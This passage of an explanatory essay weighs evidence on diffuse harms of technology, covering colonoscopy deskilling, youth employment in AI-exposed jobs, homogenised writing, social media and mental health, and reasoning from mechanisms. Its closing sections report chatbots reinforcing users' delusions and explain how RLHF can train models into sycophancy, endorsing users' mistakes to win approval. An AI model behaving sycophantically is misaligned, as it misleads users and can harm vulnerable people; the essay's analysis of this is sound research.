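Researchers can instead compare whole populations. They might find, for example, that villages with clean water have less childhood illness than villages without it. But the epidemiologist Michael Marmot notes in *Economic and social determinants of disease* that such comparisons raise the suspicion of an "ecological fallacy", wrongly inferring something about individuals from a pattern among groups. For example, 20% of people in one city might use a chatbot every day and 10% might be lonely, while in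 another city 60% use it and 14% are lonely. Even so, every lonely person in both cities could be someone who never uses the chatbot.

Comparing one population before and after AI arrives is also difficult because other things change during the same years and because someone must have measured the outcome beforehand. A school that wants to know whether chatbots have weakened its pupils' essays needs essays written under similar conditions before 2022, and a later study can't replace them if the school didn't keep them.

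### Detection rates in colonoscopy

Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into bowel cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of patients in whom they find at least one. Clinics record this rate routinely, so researchers can use it to study whether doctors who work with AI become worse at finding adenomas without it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks suspicious growths on the screen. The centres then used it for only some examinations, and the comparison covered only the 1,443 patients examined without it. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was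 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to the medical news service HMP Global Learning Network, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true fall could be small.

A patient cannot tell when a doctor has missed an adenoma, and a doctor who sees a few dozen patients a month could not notice a six-point drop in her own detection rate, so the harm would be both diffuse and hidden. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him. He suggested that over-reliance on the software was partly responsible.

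In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall, because the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the centres introduced AI and tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. Examinations with AI in the later period also had a lower detection rate, 25.3%, than those without AI in the earlier one. Trials have generally found that AI increases detection, so either the doctors had lost more skill than the software made up for, or something else had changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients.

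A comparison group of similar centres that had not yet introduced AI would have helped to separate these explanations. There is also contrary evidence from a study by Okumura and colleagues, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from the software over time. The Polish result is a good reason to monitor doctors' detection rates without AI wherever clinics adopt it, but three months at four centres are not enough to show that AI generally erodes doctors' skills.

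### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, an American payroll company, to look for signs that AI is changing employment. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms and ranked occupations by how much language models could speed up their tasks.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. In the other three-fifths, it grew by about 10%. If employment in the exposed jobs had grown at the same rate, it would have been 1.10 times its starting level instead of 0.89, so the shortfall is

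1 − 0.89/1.10 = 19%.

Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers arose because firms hired fewer of them, not because firms dismissed more.

Even a gap this large would barely change total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the exposed jobs at the start, so the shortfall is at most about 1% of all jobs. This helps explain why the evidence seems contradictory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment, and others that found declines among young workers.

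Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, then adjusted for other differences between the jobs. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

| Adjustment | Gap for ages 22–25, firms followed since 2018 (percentage points) | Gap for ages 22–25, firms followed since 2021 (percentage points) |
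|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 (not significant) |
| All three | −8.0 (not significant) | −5.1 (not significant) |

Adjusting for education changes the estimate the most, and whether to do so depends on why graduates are doing badly. If the pandemic damaged their education, employers may be avoiding them for reasons unrelated to AI, and the adjusted figure is better. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure.

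Employment in the exposed occupations was also following an unusual path before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed jobs, their employment of young workers rose by about 13 percentage points early in the pandemic and has since fallen by about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 are harder to explain as a return to normal, because the decline continued for more than three years after relative employment had returned to its earlier level.

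The ADP figures may also overstate the national change. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey's 95% confidence interval runs from a 5.5-point gap to a 1.1-point gap in the opposite direction. ADP's sample has few very small firms and a high share of exposed occupations, so its trends may not match national ones.

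### The remote-work explanation

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that earlier studies may have mistaken the effect of remote work for that of AI. Junior employees need supervision and learn from colleagues, and both are harder when everyone works from home. The jobs people can do at home are mostly the ones AI can assist with. Across 683 occupations, the rank correlation between exposure to remote work and exposure to AI is 0.77.

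Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Separately, AI exposure and remote work predicted the decline in junior hiring about equally well. In occupations two standard deviations higher on either measure, the junior share of new hires had fallen around five percentage points by 2025. When they included both measures in the same analysis, the estimate for remote work remained, but the one for AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

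The timing gives their explanation some support. The economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. AI cannot have started that decline, although it could have prolonged or deepened it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that their gap remains after adjusting for remote work, as the table shows, even when they use Lambert and Schindler's own measure. They also find slower growth for young workers in exposed jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. When they replicated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on the ADP data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They attribute the disagreement mainly to the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and advertisements, and partly to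 the definition of a junior worker, since Lambert and Schindler used job titles and work history while they used age.

The quality of the two measures also matters. Lambert and Schindler measured remote work by the share of advertisements that offered it, which is close to what employers did. Their AI measure is a language model's estimate of which tasks AI could speed up, whether or not any employer used AI for them. When two causes overlap this much, a statistical model tends to attribute the effect to the one measured more accurately. Lambert and Schindler simulated this and concluded that the AI measure would have to be implausibly inaccurate to explain their result. They could not check the measure against actual AI use because no comparable adoption data exist.

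Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the American government's monthly household survey to study unemployment. They found no spike among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job did not change the result. They found some evidence of a link between unemployment and remote work.

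That null result is evidence against a sudden wave of unemployed graduates, but it does not contradict the payroll figures. If a graduate who wanted to be a programmer takes a job in a café, the survey counts them as employed, while the payroll data show one fewer junior programmer. The survey also covers far fewer people in each age group and occupation than the payroll data. Fairlie and Wu stress that larger effects could still appear, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*.

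The payroll records are good evidence that fewer young people are entering jobs exposed to AI at ADP's client firms. How much of this is due to AI is unsettled, and reasonable adjustments to the same data produce estimates that differ by a factor of two or three. Comparing firms that adopted AI with similar firms that didn't would help, although early adopters may differ in other ways, such as having already planned to cut junior staff.

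### The variety of writing and ideas

AI could help every user and still harm the group by making their work more alike. No single essay can show this, because variety is a property of a collection. Researchers usually measure it by giving every pair of texts a score for how different they are, then averaging:

variety = sum of the differences between all pairs / number of pairs.

If a hundred pupils each submit a slightly better essay but all make the same argument, the average mark rises and the essays become less varied. No pupil loses anything she could notice, and a study that compared only marks would find a benefit.

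In *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (2025), Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed experiments in which people had invented products or solved everyday problems with or without ChatGPT. The original researchers had found that ChatGPT made individual ideas more creative. Meincke and colleagues found that it also made them more similar to one another. Asked to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, several people who had never met gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

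Writing can also become more similar by moving towards one culture's habits. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about subjects such as food and festivals. With suggestions from an AI model, the Indian participants' writing became more like the Americans'.

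These were controlled comparisons, so they are good evidence that AI assistance can reduce variety. They are weaker evidence about whole populations, because everyone in such an experiment uses the same model for the same task, while in ordinary life people use different models and ask them different things. Using different models may preserve less variety than one would expect. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) found that models from different developers often give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, such as for a metaphor about time.

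Scientific abstracts offer a rare baseline from before language models because archives have kept them unchanged. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak and colleagues (2025) examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They projected each word's 2024 frequency from earlier trends, then looked for words that appeared far more often than projected. From the excess, they estimated that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts.

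This shows that AI has changed how a large population writes, but shared use of the word "delve" is a surrogate for the harm people worry about, which is a narrower range of ideas. Scientists could be using the same phrases to report more varied research. To find out, researchers would need to compare the hypotheses and methods in papers from before and after 2022, and separate the effects of AI from those of changes in funding and research trends.

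### The dispute over social media

Researchers have argued for years about whether social media harms adolescents' mental health. They have much larger datasets than anyone has for chatbots, but they still disagree, partly about what a small correlation means.

Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. They ran thousands of defensible analyses, which differed in how they defined and adjusted the variables, and looked at the whole range of results. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Regularly eating potatoes had almost as negative an association with well-being, and wearing glasses had a more negative one. They concluded that the effect was too small to justify a change in policy.

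*Media Use Is Linked to Lower Psychological Well-Being* (Twenge and Campbell, 2019) used similar surveys of American and British adolescents and drew the opposite conclusion. It reported that heavy users of digital media were 48% to 171% more likely than light users to be unhappy, low in well-being or at risk of suicide, depending on the measure.

Some of the difference comes from comparing extremes instead of averaging over everyone, but even Orben and Przybylski's 0.4% can sound trivial or alarming. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. If half of adolescents are heavy users, their average distress is then about 0.13 standard deviations higher than the other half's. If 10% of light users exceed the threshold for depression, about 12.4% of heavy users would. Among ten million heavy users, that is about 240,000 extra cases, if the technology causes the whole difference.

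Low explained variation between individuals is a poor reason to dismiss a harm. Marmot reports that in a study of British civil servants, age, smoking and employment grade together explained only 7% of the individual variation in deaths from lung cancer, although 95% of those deaths occurred in smokers. Most smokers do not die of lung cancer, so smoking poorly predicts which of them will.

But a confounder can produce a small correlation much more easily than a large one. If family conflict has a correlation of 0.25 with both screen time and distress, it will create a correlation of about 0.06 between them even if screens have no effect. This is why the comparisons with eating potatoes and wearing glasses are useful. Few people believe that eating potatoes causes adolescents distress, so the association between the two shows how large a correlation can appear in these surveys without a plausible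 causal link. Smoking was different because smokers' risk of lung cancer was many times that of non-smokers, a difference too large for any likely confounder to explain.

Twenge's collaborator Jonathan Haidt argues that individual correlations understate the harm because social media changes life for a whole age group. A girl who deletes her account may be lonelier than before if all her friends stay online. This is Rose's point about universal exposure. It could be right, but it makes the claim harder to test. Haidt relies partly on the rise in adolescent depression after about 2012, when smartphones became common. Candice Odgers, reviewing his book *The Anxious Generation* in *Nature* in 2024, objected that most of the evidence is correlational and that adolescents who are already unwell may use social media more.

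Better designs can reduce this disagreement. Facebook opened to American universities in stages from 2004, and *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared students at universities that had it with students at universities that did not yet. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. Because whole universities gained access together, the estimate includes effects on students who did not join. It applies to students using an early version of Facebook, not to 13-year-olds watching short videos. Researchers cannot use this design to study the original release of ChatGPT, because it became available across the United States on the same day.

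## When theory can justify belief in an effect nobody has measured

Some effects are too small or too slow for any study so far to detect, and people who believe in them often argue from theory. A critic of the video app might reason that its software picks whatever keeps people watching, that many people watch in bed, that those who watch longer fall asleep later, and that they still have to get up at the same time. She concludes that the app must be making them sleep less. Suppose several studies have looked for this effect and not found it. The critic says the studies were too small, and the company replies that she is clinging to a theory that the evidence has refuted.

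Which of them is right depends on what the studies could have detected. She can reasonably keep most of her belief if the studies would probably have missed a loss of the size her mechanism implies, but she should give most of it up if they would probably have found it.

### What a null result does to a belief based on theory

Suppose theoretical reasoning justifies a 60% belief that an app shortens each user's sleep by three minutes a night, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A null result multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, (1 − power) / (1 − false-alarm rate). With a 5% false-alarm rate, a trial with about 1,000 people in each group has 20% power to detect a three-minute effect. Its ratio is 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, so a null result lowers the belief to about 56%. A trial with about 8,400 people in each group has 90% power and a ratio of 0.105, so a null result lowers the belief to about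 14%.

| Power of the study | Belief after a null result, starting from 30% | Starting from 60% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 56% | 88% |
| 50% | 18% | 44% | 83% |
| 80% | 8% | 24% | 65% |
| 90% | 4% | 14% | 49% |

Good studies that find no effect should quickly lower even very high confidence that the effect exists. Someone who starts out 90% confident should be 49% confident after one null result from a study with 90% power, and about 9% confident after a second independent one.

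These figures assume that the theory predicts a loss of exactly three minutes. Many theories imply only that an effect exists, and a null result then changes which sizes remain plausible. Suppose the critic divides her 60% equally among losses of three, five and ten minutes, and the trial with 1,000 people in each group finds no effect.

| Sleep lost per night | Belief before | Power of the trial | Belief after |
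|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20% | 96% | 1% |
| 5 minutes | 20% | 46% | 16% |
| 3 minutes | 20% | 20% | 24% |
| None | 40% | – | 58% |

Her belief in some loss falls only to 42%, but a ten-minute loss is now very unlikely, and a three-minute loss is slightly more likely than before. She can fairly predict a smaller effect, as long as she admits that her claim has changed and drops any argument that relied on ten minutes. If she lowers her prediction after every study, no result can count against her.

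### Where the starting belief comes from

The starting belief affects the answer as much as the studies do, and people who like a theory tend to start out believing it too strongly. For example, Benjamin Spock, who wrote a best-selling guide for parents, reasoned that a baby lying on its back might inhale vomit and die, so he advised putting babies to sleep on their fronts. Parents followed this advice until studies showed that babies should sleep on their backs. Aronson (2016), in *When I use a word . . . Mechanisms and evidence*, gives this as one of several medical cases in which people acted on a mechanism without first checking that the predicted outcome occurs.

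One way to avoid an overconfident starting belief is to list the steps in the argument and estimate the probability of each. If an argument has five steps and each has an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones do, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Without this calculation, people can easily feel 80% sure of the conclusion because every step sounds likely.

This multiplication can also underestimate the probability of the effect. Each link should be given the probability it has if the earlier links hold, which may be much higher than 80%. If the first link has an 80% chance and each later one has a 95% chance given those before it, the whole chain has a 65% chance. The effect may also arise through a second chain. If that chain is independent of the first and each has a 33% chance, the probability that at least one holds is 55%.

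A sceptic can lower the product by dividing links. If she splits one of the five links into two and gives each half 80%, the total drops from 33% to 26%, although nobody has learned anything. Each half should get about 89% if the whole link has an 80% chance. Believers make the opposite mistake when they leave links out, because an argument with five links looks 64% likely to someone who has noticed only two of them.

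### How much weight mechanisms deserve

Supporters of evidence-based medicine, who want doctors to rely on systematic research, rank randomised trials near the top of their hierarchies of evidence. Fiorentino and Dammann describe how these hierarchies place mechanistic reasoning among the least trustworthy kinds of evidence. Cases like Spock's advice explain the low rank, but a ranking of study designs leaves out statistical power. The trial of treatments for bleeding veins had a 5% chance of detecting the difference it looked for, so its null result was no evidence either way. It would still rank above any argument from mechanism because it was a trial.

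In *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy*, Clarke, Gillies and colleagues (2013) argue that evidence of mechanisms complements evidence of correlation and is not inferior to it. Each can make up for a weakness in the other. A correlation between app use and short sleep may arise because poor sleepers reach for their phones, but a well-supported mechanism by which app use shortens sleep makes that less likely to be the whole explanation. A mechanism may also operate as the theory describes while a second one cancels its effect, and correlational evidence can show the net effect.

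In 2007, the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism that can account for it. Under this view, known as the Russo–Williamson thesis, a mechanism does not establish a cause if studies of the effect have found only null results.

The thesis also seems to rule out inferring a cause from a correlation that nobody can explain, which is harder to accept. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The death rate among mothers there fell from about 11% in 1846 to about 1% in 1848. Semmelweis could not explain this to his colleagues' satisfaction, because scientists had not yet shown that germs cause disease, but he had surely found a cause of the deaths. Defenders of the thesis can reply that it requires evidence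 that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of how it works. Wilde (2022), in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis*, argues that they must either keep a strong version of the thesis and deny a plausible counterexample, or weaken it and give up their preferred account of what causal claims explain in medicine.

The thesis concerns when a causal claim is established, so the app's critic can accept that her claim has not been established and still think it 56% likely to be true.

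The philosopher of medicine Jeremy Howick argues that good controlled studies can establish a cause without evidence of a mechanism. He also argues that mechanistic reasoning has more problems than its supporters assume, but should count as evidence where those problems can be overcome. *Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2010) sets two conditions. The chain of inference from cause to outcome must be complete, and the reasoning must take account of complexity, such as other mechanisms that the same cause sets off. They regard reasoning that fails these conditions as unreliable in the same way as a badly run trial.

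In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie ask what a result in one place implies about another. They discuss a programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that taught mothers how to feed young children, after which malnutrition fell. A similar programme in Bangladesh achieved little. In many households there, men bought the food and the mother-in-law shared it out, so teaching the mother had little effect on what the child ate. The programme had worked in Tamil Nadu because of supporting factors missing in Bangladesh.

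Cartwright's point also applies to null results. If researchers tested the video app on retired people, who can sleep late, they would probably find no lost sleep. That result would be weak evidence about people with jobs, because the theory depends on having to get up at a fixed time. Knowing the mechanism helps here, but Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, warn against relying on it too much, partly because scientists' understanding of a mechanism is often incomplete and mechanisms can behave paradoxically.

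### When a mechanism can raise a cancer classification

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) has rules for combining theory with inconclusive studies. It classifies substances and other exposures by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. Group 1 means carcinogenic to humans, Group 2A probably carcinogenic, Group 2B possibly carcinogenic, and Group 3 not classifiable. Under IARC's *Preamble* (2019), experts grade the human studies, the animal studies and the evidence about mechanisms separately, then combine the grades to reach a classification. Human evidence is "limited" if a causal link is credible but chance or bias could also explain the findings, and "inadequate" if studies are missing, poor or inconclusive.

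| Studies of people | Studies of animals | Evidence about mechanisms | Usual classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Not needed | Not needed | Group 1 |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed people | Group 1 |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells or tissues | Group 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong | Group 2A |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong | Group 2B |
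| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the animals' mechanism does not operate in people | Group 3 |

Strong evidence about a mechanism can raise a classification when studies of people are inconclusive, and can lower one based on animal studies. Such evidence cannot put a substance in Group 1 ("carcinogenic to humans") without sufficient evidence from animals. Without supporting studies of people or animals, it normally leads only to "possibly carcinogenic", although a substance can reach Group 2A ("probably carcinogenic") if its mechanism places it in the same class as known or probable carcinogens.

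The table gives mechanisms this power only where the human evidence is limited or inadequate, not where good studies suggest there is no effect. For that finding, IARC requires several high-quality studies that cover the full range of exposure, show no increase in risk, have narrow confidence intervals and make bias an unlikely explanation. Cancer can take more than 20 years to appear, so follow-up much shorter than about 30 years does not count. Even then, IARC notes, these studies can't exclude a very small risk. IARC's approach is close to the Bayesian answer, since theory keeps its influence until a study that could have detected the effect fails to find it. By a similar standard, no study could yet rule out a harm from chatbots that takes decades to develop.

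In 2023 an IARC working group applied the rules to PFOA, a chemical long used to make non-stick coatings. According to IARC's *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) and Perfluorooctanesulfonic Acid (PFOS)* (2025), the group found limited evidence in people, based on associations with kidney and testicular cancer, and sufficient evidence in animals. It also found strong evidence from exposed people that PFOA has characteristics of carcinogens, such as suppressing the immune system. The group therefore placed PFOA in Group 1. It placed the related chemical PFOS, for which the evidence in people was inadequate, in Group 2B. *Understanding IARC's PFOA and PFOS carcinogenicity assessments* (2024) argues that the group overstated the evidence for both chemicals, and describes the associations in people as weak and inconsistent.

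Critics also object to what IARC accepts as evidence of a mechanism. Its experts look for ten key characteristics of carcinogens, such as damaging DNA or causing chronic inflammation. IARC's *Key Characteristics-associated End-points for Evaluating Mechanistic Evidence of Carcinogenic Hazards* (2025) confirms that the experts do not have to show the sequence of events by which a substance causes cancer. The evidence may therefore show only that a substance resembles known carcinogens, which falls well short of the complete chain that Howick and colleagues require.

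Such a resemblance proves less when more harmless substances share it. IARC based its list on the properties of known human carcinogens, which shows how often carcinogens have each characteristic but not how often other substances do. Suppose 90% of carcinogens cause oxidative stress, a build-up of reactive molecules that can damage cells. If 30% of harmless substances also cause it, finding it triples the odds that a substance is a carcinogen. If 80% do, the odds rise by only an eighth. IARC already advises caution about oxidative stress for this reason. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, argues that other characteristics need similar warnings. Its members would benefit from lower classifications, but researchers can check the objection by testing more harmless substances.

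### Radiation below the doses that studies can measure

High doses of ionising radiation cause cancer, and the risk rises roughly in proportion to the dose. The linear no-threshold model extends that line down to zero:

extra risk = k × dose.

Under this model, no dose is completely safe. Standard estimates are that 100 millisieverts (mSv) adds about half a percentage point to a person's lifetime risk of dying from cancer. A CT scan of the abdomen delivers about 10 mSv, so it would add about 0.05 percentage points. About 20% of Americans die of cancers other than blood cancers such as leukaemia, so researchers would have to detect a rise from 20% to 20.05%.

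| Dose | Extra cancer deaths per 100,000 people, if the model is right | People needed in each group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mSv | 5,000 | 1,100 |
| 100 mSv | 500 | 100,000 |
| 10 mSv | 50 | 10 million |
| 1 mSv | 5 | 1 billion |

A comparison with 100,000 people in each group would have about a 6% chance of detecting a real effect at 10 mSv, so someone 60% confident that the effect exists should stay about 60% confident after a null result. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, which issues recommendations on radiation safety, acknowledges that below about 100 mSv, small biases and ordinary variation in cancer rates increasingly obscure any effect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) quotes this passage in a 2026 proposed rule. At a few tens of millisieverts, studies of people generally cannot show on their own whether there is an extra risk.

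The case for the model therefore depends on mechanism. Radiation damages DNA, and even a single particle or ray passing through a cell may do so. NRC staff have argued that a threshold could exist only if cells repaired such damage perfectly at low doses, or if a single particle or ray could not cause any effect, and they considered both unlikely. A 2020 analysis that the NRC cites concludes that any threshold would be no higher than about 10 mSv.

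Opponents of the linear no-threshold model point out that cells can repair damage and adapt at small doses, so the true risk may be lower than the model predicts. The NRC acknowledges this and adds that the margin of error for the risk at low doses includes zero. Some opponents also claim that low doses are beneficial. Three petitions asked the NRC in 2015 to abandon the model, mainly on that ground, and the NRC rejected them in *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021). AIP reports that a 2025 executive order from President Trump criticised the model as lacking a "sound scientific basis".

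The NRC nevertheless kept the linear model in its proposed rule, published on 15 July 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026), because it found no alternative with enough scientific support. It proposed instead to drop the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", which it says has led operators to spend heavily to reduce very small doses. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, reports that people near nuclear sites could receive higher doses as a result. The rule was still a proposal in late November 2026.

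Regulators use similar models for other hazards, including environmental exposures and some chemotherapy drugs (Seel and Stein, *How to Regulate Radiation Exposure*). The model for radiation has better support than most arguments about unmeasured effects, because researchers have measured the same harm from the same cause at higher doses. They have also checked the extrapolation in one case, that of radon, a radioactive gas. Uranium miners breathe large amounts of it, and people in ordinary houses breathe much less. IARC cites studies of radon in homes as an example of risk in line with the level of exposure.

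### The heart drugs that increased deaths

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die if their hearts produced frequent extra beats. They also had drugs that suppressed extra beats, and many prescribed them to prevent deaths, although no trial had shown that the drugs did.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the theory. The investigators first gave patients one of the drugs, and enrolled in the main comparison only those whose extra beats it suppressed. They randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs encainide and flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

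The drugs had suppressed extra beats in everyone in the comparison, as the theory required. The mistake was to assume that this would prolong life. Doctors had evidence that extra beats and deaths occurred together, but extra beats may be more a sign of a damaged heart than a cause of death. Doctors also already knew that the drugs could trigger dangerous rhythms.

Before the trial, someone who was 60% confident that the drugs worked might have assigned the other 40% to the possibility that they had no effect. She should have assigned some of it to the possibility that they killed people. Theories that predict harm can also be wrong about the direction of an effect.

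### Tests for an argument from theory

The precedents suggest five tests for deciding how much belief such an argument deserves. The simplest is whether each link in the argument has support independent of the conclusion. The theory behind CAST failed this test because nobody had checked whether suppressing irregular heartbeats improved survival. Single links are often much easier to test than the whole argument. A few hundred volunteers might be enough to show that the video app's software lengthens evening viewing, even if detecting the lost sleep takes thousands.

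The argument should also predict a size. Suppose experiments show that the software adds ten minutes of viewing an evening, that 60% of this happens in bed, and that each extra minute in bed delays sleep by half a minute. The predicted loss is

10 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3 minutes.

Once the critic has predicted the size of the effect, she can work out which studies could have detected it. Until then, neither she nor the company can tell whether the null results count against her claim. An effect can shrink quickly along a causal chain. If each of five steps passes on half the effect, only about 3% reaches the end, so the predicted effect may be tiny even if every step in the argument is correct.

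Someone has to look for mechanisms that would counteract the predicted effect. If half of the extra viewing replaces late-night television, the app's users lose about a minute and a half instead of three. The linear no-threshold model is similarly weak at very low doses, because nobody knows exactly how much repair and adaptation reduce the risk. The search for counteracting mechanisms should happen before the result is known, because someone who believes in the effect can always find one to explain a null result.

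A successful prediction supports a theory most when it would probably have failed if the theory were false. The critic might predict that heavy users lose sleep on work nights but not at weekends, when they can get up late. If poor sleepers just use their phones more, heavy users should sleep worse at weekends too. Suppose the predicted pattern has an 80% chance of appearing if her theory is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Finding it would raise her belief from 60% to 92%, and failing to find it would lower her belief to 25%. A prediction that some users will complain of tiredness is nearly certain to succeed either way, so its success would barely change her belief. She also has to make the prediction before anyone sees the data, because people can explain almost any pattern afterwards.

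Finally, believers should name a finding that would change their minds and that somebody could obtain. The critic might agree in advance that a null result from a trial with 8,400 people in each group would reduce her belief to 14%. Nobody can run the equivalent study for a dose of 1 mSv, because it would need a billion people in each group, so the finding has to concern a link in the argument instead. Evidence that cells repair all the damage below a certain dose would refute the linear no-threshold model for those doses, even if nobody had counted any cancers.

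## Theory-based predictions about deployed AI and how they have fared

Some theories about AI produced predictions early enough for later data to test them. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who later led the Danish study of health records, suggested in an August 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots could feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. ChatGPT had been out for nine months, and there were no verified cases. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he describes the idea as a gut feeling he had after trying the chatbots himself.

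### How specific the 2023 warning was

*The Parallel Consultation* describes Østergaard's mechanism as having two parts. Talking to a chatbot feels so much like talking to a person that it may unsettle someone who knows it is a machine, and few users understand how chatbots work, which leaves room for paranoia. He illustrated the risk with imagined patients. According to Dolan's *ChatGPT psychosis* (2025), one believed that a foreign intelligence agency was spying on him through the chatbot, and another that he and the chatbot had devised a plan to save the planet.

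The editorial named the people at risk and the kind of harm, but not how many people would be affected, how soon, or after how much use, so almost any number of cases would have been consistent with it. Some cases would have appeared even if chatbots made nobody worse, because people with delusions tend to work new technology into them. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that patients in earlier decades believed that radio, television or websites were sending them personal messages. A case in which a patient thinks spies are watching him through ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence for Østergaard's theory.

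The planet-saving plan is a more distinctive prediction because the conversation itself helps to build the belief. The transcripts from San Francisco and London show chatbots helping to build beliefs in this way, but they don't establish that the chatbots caused the illness. Østergaard says he is "quite certain" that chatbots can cause it, but adds that his opinion is uninteresting until someone tests it.

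The explanation has also changed since 2023. In his follow-up editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (2025), Østergaard emphasised that chatbots tend to confirm whatever users tell them. In *Characterizing the spiral* (2026), Augustin, Pollak and Morrin propose, as a guide to research, an "amplification spiral" that combines this tendency with two others, mirroring the user's language and generating highly personal content. Because they proposed it after the first cases had appeared, those cases cannot independently test it.

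The old and new explanations make different predictions that researchers could test. If the uncanny realism of the conversation causes the harm, a lifelike chatbot should be dangerous even when it disagrees with the user. If agreement causes it, a chatbot that challenges false beliefs should be safer, however lifelike it is. Østergaard has called for experiments that vary how readily a chatbot agrees.

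### From human ratings to sycophancy

Researchers also predicted models' tendency to agree with users. In 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, Ajeya Cotra argued in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* that a model trained to win human approval might learn to seek it by any means, including telling people what they want to hear. She called such a model a sycophant.

The mechanism follows from how developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two replies, many times over. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

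The argument starts from the claim that people favour replies that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed existing comparisons of replies and found that raters were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites this finding as evidence that human judgments contribute to sycophancy.

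The reward model then turns those choices into scores. Under the usual formula,

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Suppose raters choose the reply that agrees with the user 55% of the time when two replies are otherwise equally good. The reward model then learns to score agreement higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

Training can greatly amplify this small difference. In the standard mathematical treatment, a fully trained chatbot gives each reply with

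new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β),

where a smaller β lets the chatbot move further from its earlier behaviour. Training therefore multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by e^(0.2/β). If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4 times. A chatbot that used to endorse a user's mistake 20% of the time would now do so 65% of the time, although raters preferred agreement by only 55 to 45.

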